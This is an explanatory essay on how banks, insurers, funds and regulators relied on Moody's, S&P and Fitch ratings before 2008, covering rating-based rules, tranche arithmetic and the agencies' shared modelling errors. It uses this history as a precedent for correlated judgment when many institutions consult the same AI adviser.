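# Shared reliance on credit rating agencies before 2008 as a precedent for correlated judgment

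## Credit ratings and their users before 2008

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies issue these grades, and before 2008 Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the business. Banks, insurers, pension funds and regulators in many countries used the three firms' grades to judge securities built out of American home loans. Many of those grades proved far too high. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 securities built from pools of loans and other debts. Nearly a third of them had carried the top grade.

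Institutions now use AI models as advisers, consulting them on judgments that the institutions still formally make themselves. If many institutions consult the same AI adviser, or a few similar ones, they may make the same mistakes together, as the users of credit ratings did. Or the damage before 2008 may have depended on features of finance that AI advice lacks.

### What a rating means

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) defines a rating as an agency's opinion, on a specific date, of the creditworthiness of a company, security or obligation. A committee of analysts decides the rating by simple majority vote. The analysts use public filings and confidential material from the issuer (the company or other body selling the debt), but they generally do not audit what the issuer gives them. The Commission wrote the report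 for Congress after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had kept its rating as a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy.

S&P and Fitch use the same letters, and Moody's spells the same ranks differently. Grades from AAA to BBB are "investment grade", and everything below is "speculative grade". Pluses and minuses, or the numbers 1 to 3 at Moody's, divide most grades further. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports the default rates below, which Fitch estimated from past corporate bonds.

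| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Share of bonds defaulting within ten years (Fitch) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | Aaa | 0.19% |
| AA | Aa | 0.89% |
| A | A | 1.85% |
| BBB | Baa | 3.74% |
| BB | Ba | 13.53% |
| B | B | 27.67% |
| CCC | Caa | 48.52% |

The investment-grade range is divided into ten grades, counting pluses and minuses, but yearly default rates within it run only from 0.02% to 0.75%. Coval and colleagues point out that an agency must therefore estimate a bond's chance of default very precisely to give it the right grade.

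S&P and Fitch graded bonds mainly by the probability of default, while Moody's graded them by expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors would lose in a default. Moody's benchmark for an Aaa bond was an expected loss under 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a holding of $1 million. Bonds with the same probability of default can have very different expected losses. If two bonds each have a 1% chance of default, but one would still pay back 90 cents on the dollar and the other only 10 cents, the expected loss on the second is nine times as large.

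Users mostly ignored the difference and treated Aaa and AAA as one grade, though the two could differ widely. Fitch's rate for AAA bonds implies that about 0.1% of them default within five years. If investors recover half their money, the expected loss is about 0.05%, some thirty times Moody's benchmark. Because Fitch's figure is an estimate from past defaults and Moody's is a benchmark, the gap doesn't prove that Fitch graded more leniently. The agencies stressed that they meant ratings only as a ranking from safer to less safe. But investors need a number to decide how much to hold in reserve, and many read the grades as if they provided one.

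### Three firms, and who paid them

John Moody published his first bond ratings in 1909, in a book on railroad bonds that he sold to investors. Fitch and the two companies that later merged into S&P had entered the business by the mid-1920s. For decades, the agencies supported themselves by selling manuals and subscriptions to investors.

In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, rather than subscribers, for grades on the issuers' debt, according to a history by the economist Lawrence White for the Mercatus Center, a US research institute. Subscribers still paid for detailed reports and access to analysts, but the larger agencies gave the grades themselves away.

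In 1975, the SEC named three agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs), meaning that US regulators would accept their ratings. It added only four more over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that regulation had by then pushed these three to the centre of the US bond market, so any mistakes they made were virtually certain to have serious consequences.

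When an issuer pays for its own rating, the agency has a reason to be generous. Most speakers at SEC hearings on the subject in November 2002 considered this conflict of interest manageable. They reasoned that an agency's reputation was worth more to it than any one client, and that a single issuer typically provided less than 1% of an agency's revenue. This argument suited a market in which many companies each issued bonds occasionally, but it became weaker once the agencies' growth came from securities that a small number of investment banks assembled repeatedly. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating such securities and 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. Senator Carl Levin, who led an inquiry for a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, said in 2010 that the three agencies' combined annual revenue had risen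 from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex instruments.

### How risky loans became AAA securities

A mortgage security, often called an RMBS (residential mortgage-backed security), is a bond whose payments come from a pool of home loans. In the simplest kind, every investor owns an equal share of whatever the borrowers pay. The securities discussed here are instead divided into tranches, which rank investors by who gets paid first. Senior tranches are paid before junior ones, so when borrowers fail to pay, the junior investors lose their money before the senior investors lose any.

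Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two loans. Each loan is due to pay $1 and has a 10% chance of paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two tranches, each promising $1. The senior investor gets the first dollar that comes in and the junior investor gets the second. The junior investor goes unpaid if either loan fails. If the loans fail independently, the chance of that is 19%. The senior investor goes unpaid only if both fail, and the chance of that is 1%, a tenth of the risk on either loan.

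The result depends on whether the loans fail independently. If they always fail together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, as often as each loan, so ranking the investors does not make the senior tranche any safer than a single loan. Default correlation is 0 for independent loans and 1 for loans that always fail together. If p is the chance that a given loan fails and q is the chance that both do, the default correlation is (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)). In the two-loan pool, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the senior investor's risk from 1% to 2.8%.

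Bankers then applied the same method to the riskier tranches it produced. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security, itself divided into tranches, whose payments come from a pool of other debts. In the years before the crisis, these debts were often the riskier tranches of mortgage securities. In the example, the bank can pair the junior tranche with an identical one from another two-loan pool and rank the investors again. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches do, which happens 3.6% of the time, again well below the 10% risk of the original loans.

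Real CDOs worked on this principle at a much larger scale. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes how bankers bought tranches rated BBB or A, which had been hard to sell, and turned them into new securities with mostly AAA ratings. The agencies accepted the bankers' argument that a pool of many such tranches was diversified, so that if one went bad, the next was unlikely to go bad too. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference, meaning that CDOs now bought what other buyers had refused. Some CDOs, which traders called "CDOs squared", bought mainly tranches of other CDOs.

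The structured finance market depended on ratings from the start. Few buyers could analyse a pool of thousands of loans, and issuers sought ratings on the same scale as ordinary bonds so that investors whose rules were based only on ratings could buy. Coval and colleagues call the result an "illusion of comparability". A corporate bond and a CDO could both be rated AAA, although agencies rated the first by studying one company and the second by modelling how a pool of debts would behave together.

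Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs. By value, about 90% of the mortgage securities and 84% of the CDOs received its top grade, Aaa. By Fitch's count, less than 1% of corporate bond issues were rated AAA, compared with roughly 60% of structured products, which are securities that pool debts and divide them into tranches. The 60% is a share of the number of securities rather than their value, and it is lower than Moody's percentages partly because the senior tranche of a deal is usually by far the largest. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 70% to 85% of the value of a typical deal was rated AAA, whatever kind of debt backed it.

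Most of the growth in structured securities came in the years shortly before 2008. Issuers sold 9,353 structured tranches in 2000 and 47,055 in 2006. Worldwide sales of CDOs rose from $157 billion in 2004 to $552 billion in 2006. By December 2008, structured securities made up over $11 trillion, or 35%, of outstanding US bond debt.

### Who used ratings, and for what

Issuers sought ratings because buyers wanted them. The SEC noted that a long-term corporate bond with one rating could sell for less than a similar bond with two, because buyers suspected that the issuer had tried to get a second good rating and failed.

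Ratings served several purposes for banks. They affected a bank's capital requirement, the share of an asset's value that the bank must fund with its owners' money so that it can absorb losses. Dealers used ratings to choose trading partners and to decide how much collateral to demand from them. Senior managers also used high ratings to decide which holdings they could leave alone. The chief executive of Citigroup said that a large position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

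Insurers and pension funds, among the largest owners of bonds, had investment limits tied to ratings, some set by regulators and some by their own by-laws. These limits made AAA tranches attractive. A fund that could hold only investment-grade debt could not buy a B-rated company loan, but it could buy the AAA tranche of a pool of B-rated loans, which also paid more interest than a corporate bond of the same grade. Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which savers treat much like cash, could hold only debt in the two highest short-term grades or unrated debt of similar quality.

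Companies wrote ratings into private contracts. A rating trigger is a contract term under which a downgrade forces a payment, a posting of collateral or a sale. Enron's contracts contained such triggers. Once its rating fell far enough, its trading partners could demand cash and its lenders could demand repayment, just when Enron was least able to pay. Regulators also used ratings to set the safety margins of the firms they supervised, in the United States and increasingly abroad.

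Buyers of the securities were just as widely spread. By late 2008 the Swiss bank UBS had written off $21.9 billion on CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities, Mizuho in Japan $3.9 billion, and National Australia Bank about $670 million.

Official accounts differ on how heavily these users relied on ratings. In 2003 the SEC reported that most large investment firms did their own credit analysis and treated ratings as one of several inputs. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk". Both may be right about what they examined. The SEC heard mainly from large, well-staffed firms before the boom in CDOs, when credit analysts usually studied companies with published accounts. The Commission was looking back at mortgage securities, which outsiders found much harder to check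 because there was far more to examine and fewer ways to do it.

### Correlated judgment

Correlated judgments look separate but share a source, so their errors coincide. Suppose that the committees of twenty pension funds each meet, discuss the same bond and vote to buy it. If they all relied on the same AAA rating, their votes reflect one judgment that the bond is safe, though an onlooker may count twenty. If the rating is wrong, all twenty committees make the same mistake at the same time.

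A second agency's rating protects a buyer only if that agency is likely to be right in the cases where the first is wrong. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that two or three agencies had rated more than 80% of structured tranches, so most buyers had a second opinion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission observed, however, that on CDOs the agencies' views "tended to be in sync". Agreement alone is little evidence of whether the second rating offered protection, since two careful judges who are both right will also agree.

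Error correlation, the extent to which judges tend to be wrong together, is easy to confuse with default correlation, the extent to which debts tend to fail together. Either can be high while the other is low. The mortgages in a town with one big employer may all fail when that employer closes, yet two analysts who study the town separately can make quite different mistakes about it. Loans scattered over a continent may fail independently even though every lender misjudges them with the same faulty formula.

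In the mortgage market the two were linked, because the agencies had to judge default correlation, among other things. In the two-loan pool, an agency that assumes a correlation of 0 when the true value is 0.2 will estimate the senior investor's risk at 1% instead of 2.8%. Every buyer who relies on its grade then underestimates the risk by the same factor.

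## How law and contracts tied institutions to the same ratings

Many of the institutions that relied on ratings before 2008 had little choice. From 1931, US regulators wrote the agencies' ratings into rules on what banks, insurers and funds could own and how much capital they needed. Private contracts added further requirements.

### Banks and insurers, 1931 to 1951

In 1930 Gustav Osterhus of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised a way to weight a bank's bonds by their ratings, so that one number expressed the safety of the whole portfolio. In September 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises nationally chartered banks, issued the first formal rule based on ratings. A bank could keep a bond on its books at the price it had paid if the bond was rated BBB or better, but had to write off part of the value of any bond rated lower. The law professor Frank Partnoy (1999) reports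 in *Two Thumbs Down for the Credit Rating Agencies* that many state banking supervisors then adopted the same rule.

The rule helped banks because bond prices were collapsing. A bank that had paid $100 for a BBB bond now worth $70 could still record it at $100. The economic historians Flandreau and Gaillard, quoted on the economics website Econlib, say the decision came during fire sales that threatened banks' solvency.

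In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and forbade banks to buy bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A note to the ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of these terms, and required at least two manuals to support any doubtful purchase. More than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that delegating this judgment to private agencies was "unprecedented in our history and wholly unwarranted by their records". Other critics warned that banks would come to think they could safely buy and hold a bond because of its rating. The Comptroller replied that responsibility still lay with each bank's directors and that he had no intention of delegating it.

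Gilbert Harold, who published a book on bond ratings in 1938, wrote that after the ruling a bond rated below BBB could almost never be sold to a bank. Agencies had previously rated bonds only after issuers sold them, but now issuers had reason to get the rating first. Harold also predicted that investors confined to the highest grades would look for better returns elsewhere, such as in real estate mortgages.

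Insurers came next, in 1951. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the US states coordinate insurance supervision, began requiring insurers to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. An insurer could still buy a speculative bond, but it had to tie up more of its owners' money to do so.

### One definition for hundreds of rules

The SEC's 1975 rule for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves, created the NRSRO category. Under the rule, a broker-dealer calculating its capital had to subtract a percentage, known as a haircut, from the market value of each security it held. With a 5% haircut, a $100 bond counted as $95. Bonds with good ratings got smaller haircuts, so a firm that held them could do more business with the same capital. The SEC had to specify whose ratings counted, because otherwise any new firm could have sold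 AAA ratings to whoever wanted them.

Later rules reused the NRSRO category. The Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act of 1984 defined a favoured class of private mortgage securities, which at least one NRSRO had to rate above A, in one of its two highest categories. Investors under state supervision could hold these securities as freely as US government bonds, unless their state opted out.

The SEC's rule for money market funds took its definition of an NRSRO from the broker-dealer rule. When the SEC tightened the fund rule in 1991, the agencies' short-term grades became the main test of what a fund could buy. The Securities Industry Association had objected in 1990 that the agencies did not design their grades as regulatory tools, changed their criteria over time, and weighed the same criteria differently.

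Other rules let companies with investment-grade debt use a shorter registration form, and limited the bonds that savings associations could own. Partnoy searched legal databases in the late 1990s and found more than 1,000 documents on securities regulation alone that cited NRSROs. White later told the Senate banking committee that such rules had given the agencies' judgments "the force of law".

### What the 2001 capital rule rewarded

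In November 2001, US bank regulators finished a rule on the capital that banks must hold against securitizations, which are pools of loans turned into securities. The Federal Reserve's *Joint Press Release* (2001) announced that ratings would now determine each security's risk weight, a percentage that scales the capital requirement up or down. The standard requirement was 8% of an asset's value, so a bank had to hold capital equal to the security's value × its risk weight × 8%.

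The regulators published the weights in the *Federal Register* (2001), as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*. The table below applies them to a bank holding $100 million of a security. The last column starts from a hypothetical AAA security that pays 0.5 percentage points more than the bank's cost of borrowing, and shows the margin each lower grade would need to earn the same return on capital.

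| Rating | Risk weight | Capital needed | Margin for the same return on capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million | 0.5 points |
| A | 50% | $4 million | 1.25 points |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million | 2.5 points |
| BB | 200% | $16 million | 5 points |

The bank had to hold five times as much capital for the BBB security as for the AAA one, and ten times as much for the BB security. The table did not cover positions that were unrated or rated B or lower. For some of these, the bank had to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of the position.

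The AAA security in the example earns the bank $500,000 a year on $1.6 million of capital, or about 31%. If another AAA security pays a margin of 0.2 points, it earns $200,000 on the same capital, or 12.5%. The rule gave the bank no reason to prefer the lower-paying security, even if it was much safer. A bank that trusted the ratings, or that cared only about meeting its capital requirement, would buy whichever AAA security paid most.

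But when a security pays more than others of the same grade, it is usually because some investors consider it riskier or harder to sell. The rule required the same capital for every security in a grade, so it encouraged banks to buy the AAA securities that investors trusted least. If the agencies had graded some securities too generously, these higher-paying ones were likely to be among them.

The rule also required banks to hold less capital against mortgage securities than against the loans themselves. A bank needed 4% capital against ordinary home loans, as the Mercatus Center notes, and 1.6% against mortgage securities rated AA or better. Suppose two banks each own $100 million of similar home loans. If each pools and sells its loans, then buys $100 million of AAA tranches from pools like the other's, each needs $1.6 million of capital instead of $4 million. They have shed some risk,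 because other investors own the junior tranches, but whether they have shed enough to justify a 60% cut in capital depends on the accuracy of the AAA ratings. Another Mercatus Center account, *The Recourse Rule and Its Role in the Last Crisis*, summarizes researchers' argument that the lower requirement could have contributed to the crisis.

The regulators tried to guard against bad ratings. An earlier draft of the rule let banks use the highest rating on a traded security. Commenters objected that this would encourage issuers to shop for generous ratings, so the final rule required banks to use the lowest. If an agency changed its rating, the bank had to use the new one. The regulators also kept the power to override a rating they considered inappropriate.

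Some commenters argued that the agencies did not intend ratings to measure the risks that bank capital should cover, and that an agency had a conflict of interest when the bank paid for the rating. The regulators replied that investors' reliance on ratings disciplined the agencies, and that "the market's reliance on ratings" gave the regulators confidence to rely on ratings too. This reasoning was partly circular, because after seventy years of such rules, many investors relied on ratings because regulators required it.

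The rule required fewer ratings for securities whose ratings more people were likely to depend on. A security that investors were likely to trade on the strength of its rating needed a rating from only one agency, while an untraded security needed ratings from at least two.

It also left little room for a bank's own analysis. For certain guarantees, a bank could use its internal grades, but it had to match them to the agencies' grades and make assumptions at least as conservative as theirs. Some banks could instead use software the agencies had developed, if investors already used it widely. Neither method could produce a risk weight below 100%, so a bank whose analysts judged an unrated position to be as safe as an AAA security could not use their analysis to get the AAA security's 20% weight.

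### Basel II in Europe

The US regulators noted in the Federal Register that their use of ratings was consistent with a draft from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which supervisors from many countries agree on common standards. The finished standard, Basel II, appeared in 2004. The European Union wrote it into law in 2006, and European banks applied it in stages from 2007.

Under Basel II's standard method, securitizations rated AAA or AA had a risk weight of 20%, those rated A had 50% and those rated BBB had 100%, as in the United States. BB tranches had a higher weight than in the United States, at 350%, or $28 million of capital on a $100 million holding. Basel II also extended the use of ratings to ordinary corporate loans, so a loan to an AAA company needed a fifth of the capital required for a loan to a BBB company.

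Basel II let large banks apply for permission to use their own models for ordinary loans, but even these banks had to use agency ratings for securitizations that had them. The safest tranches of a large, varied pool had a risk weight of only 7%, so a bank needed about $0.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of them.

### Ratings in private contracts

Contracts extended the use of ratings to investors and companies that no such rule covered. Pension funds and other asset owners set minimum ratings in the instructions they gave their investment managers. Many bond contracts raised a company's interest rate if an agency downgraded it.

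Firms that trade derivatives with each other depend on each other's ability to pay, often for years. Many therefore agreed on a graduated rating trigger, a table that set how much a firm with a given rating could owe the other before it had to settle in cash. A downgrade lowered the firm's limit.

A high rating could also give trustees a defence if a bond failed, which they would not have if they trusted private analysis over the rating. When beneficiaries challenged a trust's bond purchase in *In re Detre's Estate*, the court found the purchase proper and cited the bonds' A rating in Moody's manual for 1914.

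Bankers designed securities to fit the rating limits on what investors could buy. Partnoy describes a trust that paid a high return on a basket of speculative bonds but would lose much of its value if any one of them defaulted. S&P at first wanted to rate the trust by its weakest bond, and the intended investors could not have bought it at that rating. Bankers soon found ways around the objection and obtained a higher rating.

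### Did agencies sell information or access?

Partnoy argued in 1999 that ratings had become valuable chiefly as "regulatory licenses". A good rating let an issuer sell debt to buyers who could not otherwise hold it, and it spared those buyers regulatory costs. Issuers would pay for that access even if investors learned nothing new from the rating.

Partnoy explained the idea by imagining a private company that grades meat. At first, shoppers rely on its grades only because they have proved accurate, so the company has to be careful. Then the government bans the sale of meat that isn't Grade A and approves a few companies to award the grade. Sellers now need the grade whether or not shoppers trust it. The company can give Grade A to meat full of fat and filler and still keep its customers, as long as it keeps the government's approval. Because only a few graders are approved, they can also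 charge more.

The history of the agencies fits this argument in some respects. Demand for ratings grew in the 1930s, just as regulators began to use them, even though the agencies had recently failed to foresee the crash of 1929. It grew again after the mid-1970s, as the NRSRO rules multiplied. Partnoy also points out that traders already had another measure of credit risk, the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond. In Hong Kong they based credit derivatives on such market measures, while in the more regulated US market they used ratings.

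According to *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017), the consensus of the 1980s and 1990s was that agencies prospered because their information was good. On this view, it takes less work for a few specialists to study each borrower once than for thousands of investors to do it separately, and an agency that graded badly would lose its reputation and then its customers. The legal scholar Claire Hill defended the agencies along these lines in 2004, disputing the license argument and the need for reform.

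This view also has good evidence behind it. By 1924, seven years before the first federal rule, Moody's ratings covered nearly the whole US bond market, and investors were paying for them. Low-rated bonds have also defaulted far more often than high-rated ones. The growth of the 1930s is ambiguous, because investors want more information about borrowers after a wave of defaults, with or without new rules. Agencies also often had information that investors lacked. The SEC's Regulation FD, which has restricted companies from selectively disclosing important facts since 2000, contained an exemption for rating agencies.

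The two views are compatible, since a rating can provide both information and access. Opp, Opp and Harris model both roles in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. In their model, rules favouring high ratings always increase the number of highly rated securities, but may make ratings more or less informative. If the rules give highly rated securities a large enough advantage, the agency stops gathering information and inflates its ratings.

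A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. An agency has 100 securities to rate, of which 60 are good. Finding out which ones are good would cost the agency $20, and investors will pay $3 extra for each one it identifies as good. The rules make any AAA security worth a further *r* dollars to its buyers, and the agency collects all of this extra value in fees.

- If the agency does the research and gives only the good securities an AAA grade, it earns 60 × (3 + *r*) − 20.
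- If it skips the research and grades everything AAA, investors learn nothing, but issuers still pay for access. The agency earns 100 × *r*.

The agency earns more by grading honestly as long as *r* is below $4. Above that, it earns more by giving everyone the top grade. This can happen even if buyers know that the AAA grade is empty, because they still want a grade that lowers their capital requirement or satisfies their rules.

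*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2018) compared corporate bond ratings that agencies assigned before and after the SEC's action in 1975. Among firms with the same rating, those rated after the action were more likely to default. Firms first rated Baa, the lowest investment grade at Moody's, were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade if they received that rating after the action rather than before it. This suggests that the agencies' standards became looser. But the agencies had also begun charging issuers in the early 1970s, which gave them a separate reason to assign higher ratings, so comparing the two periods cannot easily isolate the effect of regulation.

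Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan used a cleaner test in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). In February 2003 the SEC recognized a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, as an NRSRO. The decision changed the regulatory use of Dominion's ratings but gave investors little new information, because they could already read them. Borrowing costs then fell for companies that Dominion rated more favourably than the other agencies did, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference. The effect was larger near the boundary between investment grade and speculative grade, where many rules apply.

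Kisgen and Strahan's result shows that the regulatory access a rating gave had value apart from the rating's information, as Partnoy had argued. Ratings could still carry information, and the record of defaults on corporate bonds suggests that they carried a good deal. Partnoy's license argument is stronger for mortgage securities and CDOs. Under the 2001 rule, a bank needed $6.4 million less capital to hold $100 million of such securities if they were rated AAA instead of BBB, and investors had few ways to check whether the higher rating was right.

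### Who answered for a wrong rating

Supervisors used ratings to measure the safety of banks, insurers and funds, but had little authority over how the agencies produced them. For three decades the SEC recognized NRSROs without a formal system for overseeing them. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 let the SEC register NRSROs, inspect their records and act on conflicts of interest, but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC could check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but could not order the agency to change a model the SEC considered wrong.

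One reason for this limit was that a government that set rating methods could press agencies to favour its own debt or politically important companies. Another was that a single official method would lead every agency to make the same errors. But bank regulators treated the grades as accurate enough to set capital requirements, while the limit prevented the agencies' own regulator from correcting the methods that produced them.

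Private lawsuits did little to hold rating agencies accountable. Under US securities law, an expert whose opinion appears in the official documents for a new security can be liable to investors if that opinion is misleading. The SEC exempted nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs) from this liability, but not other rating agencies.

The agencies also argued in court that ratings are opinions protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A Colorado school district sued Moody's for publishing an unfavourable assessment of bonds that the district had not hired it to rate. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's, holding that the assessment was a protected opinion. Where this protection applied fully, an investor who had relied on an inaccurate rating generally had to prove that the agency knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

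Courts did not always accept the comparison with the press. In 2003 another appeals court refused to let Fitch withhold documents as a journalist might. The court noted that Fitch generally rated only deals that clients paid it to rate, and that Fitch had been closely involved in designing the deal at issue.

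## How the agencies came to share the same errors

Coval and colleagues extend the earlier two-loan example to three loans, each with a 10% chance of failing, and three tranches of $1 each. If the loans fail independently, the junior tranche goes unpaid 27.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the senior one 0.1%. The middle and senior tranches, which make up two thirds of the pool, are then safer than any of the loans. This protection disappears if the loans always fail together, as it does in the two-loan pool.

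To rate a tranche correctly, an agency had to know how likely the underlying loans were to default and how correlated those defaults would be. Moody's, S&P and Fitch were all too optimistic about both at the same time.

### Why small errors mattered so much

Coval and colleagues tested the effect of wrong assumptions by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which corresponds to a grade of BB+, just below investment grade. A bond that defaulted paid back half its value. The default correlation was 0.2 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools.

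They divided each pool into three tranches. The junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche took losses above 12%. They then built a second-layer CDO by pooling the 40 middle tranches and dividing that pool at the same two points.

Each tranche's rating depended on how often it suffered losses in the simulation, compared with Fitch's historical default rates. The senior tranches, which made up 88% of each first-layer pool, were rated AAA, and the middle tranches were rated BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The second-layer pool contained only BBB- securities, yet its senior and middle tranches, which together made up 94% of the pool, were both rated AAA.

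Coval and colleagues then raised the bonds' chance of default without changing the tranches. The table below shows the grades the tranches would have deserved, without pluses or minuses.

| Tranche | 5% chance of default | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First layer, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| First layer, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second layer, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
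| Second layer, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

At a default probability of 7.5%, a single bond falls only from BB+ to BB-, but the second layer's middle tranche falls from AAA to BBB-. At 10%, that tranche falls below the lowest rating and loses half of its expected payoff. Errors about correlation have a similar effect. When the default correlation within pools rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the tranche falls from AAA to C and loses a quarter of its expected payoff, even though the bonds default no more often.

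The second layer is fragile because pooling protects investors from bad luck but not from an error in the estimated chance of default. In the simulation the 40 pools are independent, so heavy losses are unlikely to hit many of them at once. But if the bonds' true chance of default is 7.5% instead of the estimated 5%, the risk is higher in all 40 pools.

First-layer senior tranches held up much better. Doubling the bonds' chance of default to 10% reduced these tranches' expected payoff by only 0.01%, and their grade fell to A mainly because the top grades are so close together. But the mortgage CDOs that the agencies graded before 2008 resembled the second layer, since their collateral was tranches from earlier pools. By Moody's count, CDOs built on other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

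The assets in real pools were also closely linked. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs that banks had built from mortgage and similar securities between 2005 and 2007. On average, 70% of their assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were other CDOs concentrated in housing. About three quarters of the collateral dated from 2005 and 2006. A national fall in house prices would hurt nearly all of it at once.

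### What the agencies knew about falling house prices

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) explains how an agency rated a mortgage security. The agency simulated many paths for house prices and interest rates, estimated the loan losses along each path, and used those estimates to decide how large the AAA tranches could be. Analysts then adjusted the result for factors the model left out, such as the lender's quality.

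The agencies estimated losses from past loans, and the record was short. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had poor credit histories. Lenders made about $97 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. National house prices rose for almost all of that decade, and while prices rise, borrowers who cannot keep up their payments can often sell or refinance. The data therefore contained few large losses.

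In March 2007, staff of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove its ratings of subprime securities. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and annual house price growth in the low or middle single digits, in line with the previous 50 years. Fitch said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. In that case, the damage might reach tranches rated AA or AAA.

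Moody's knew that its own data were thin. Roger Stein, who led the group that built its model for subprime securities, described the method in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*. The model ran each pool of loans through 1,250 economic scenarios. Moody's then took the largest loss from any scenario and more than doubled it to get a starting point for how much protection an AAA tranche needed.

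Stein's team could not estimate that factor from historical data. Loss estimates based on past data alone were lower than the firm's mortgage analysts thought realistic, so the team raised the estimates until they matched the analysts' views. For the most extreme losses, Stein said, the historical data "provided no guidance".

This was a reasonable way to fill a gap in the data, and it made the model stricter. But it also meant that one group's opinion about how severe a housing crash could be affected every subprime deal that Moody's put through the model. If different analysts had chosen a figure for each deal, some figures would have been too mild and others too severe. Those errors could have partly cancelled out, giving some protection to an investor who owned many securities. Using a single figure for all deals removed that protection.

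Default correlations were even harder to estimate, because this required data from periods when many debts defaulted together, and the agencies largely guessed. In its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt, S&P assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia Securities, quoted by Benmelech and Dlugosz, called this assumption "outdated and implausible" in 2005. Two credit risk specialists had warned in 2003 that recessions hit many borrowers at once, and that models that left this out could not reproduce the waves of corporate defaults already seen in the United States and Japan.

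The models also influenced what bankers built. Moody's older method for CDOs rewarded managers for spreading their purchases over many sectors, so they bought securities backed by mobile-home loans, aircraft leases and mutual-fund fees. Several of these did badly in the early 2000s. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, CDO managers then turned to mortgage securities, which had a good record and which they believed they understood. In 2004 Moody's introduced a method for CDOs concentrated in one sector. Arturo Cifuentes, who analysed CDOs and testified to the Senate in 2008, made a rough calculation suggesting that the new method's assumptions were looser than the old ones, though he did not consider this conclusive.

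### Looser standards at the peak of the market

Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 deals issued between 2001 and 2007, which covered nearly 90% of the market for securities backed by subprime and other non-standard mortgages. They used each deal's subordination, the share of the deal that ranks below the AAA tranches, to measure how strictly an agency had rated it. If a deal contains $1 billion of mortgages and $850 million of its securities are AAA, subordination is 15%. For loans of the same quality, more subordination means a stricter rating.

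Deals with riskier loans should have more subordination. To check whether they did, Ashcraft and colleagues built a simple model that predicted the share of each deal's loans that would be in serious trouble within a year. They re-estimated it for every half-year, using only data available before the deals were issued, to avoid judging the agencies with hindsight.

Average subordination on subprime deals rose until the end of 2004 and then stayed roughly level until mid-2007, but predicted defaults climbed steeply in 2006 and 2007. Relative to the risk of the loans, standards therefore tightened until 2004 and loosened from early 2005. The loosening coincided with the market's busiest years, when issuers sold around 250 deals a quarter.

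The ratings were still informative, since among deals issued at the same time, those that the agencies had rated more strictly generally had more defaults. But the agencies were consistently too generous to deals with many "low-documentation" loans, for which the lender had accepted the borrower's stated income or assets without full proof. Such deals did worse than their ratings implied in every year of issue from 2001 to 2007, so the weakness was visible before the crisis.

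*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compares the ratings that one of the three big agencies gave 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the output of the agency's own model. On average, the share of each CDO rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported. The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of cases.

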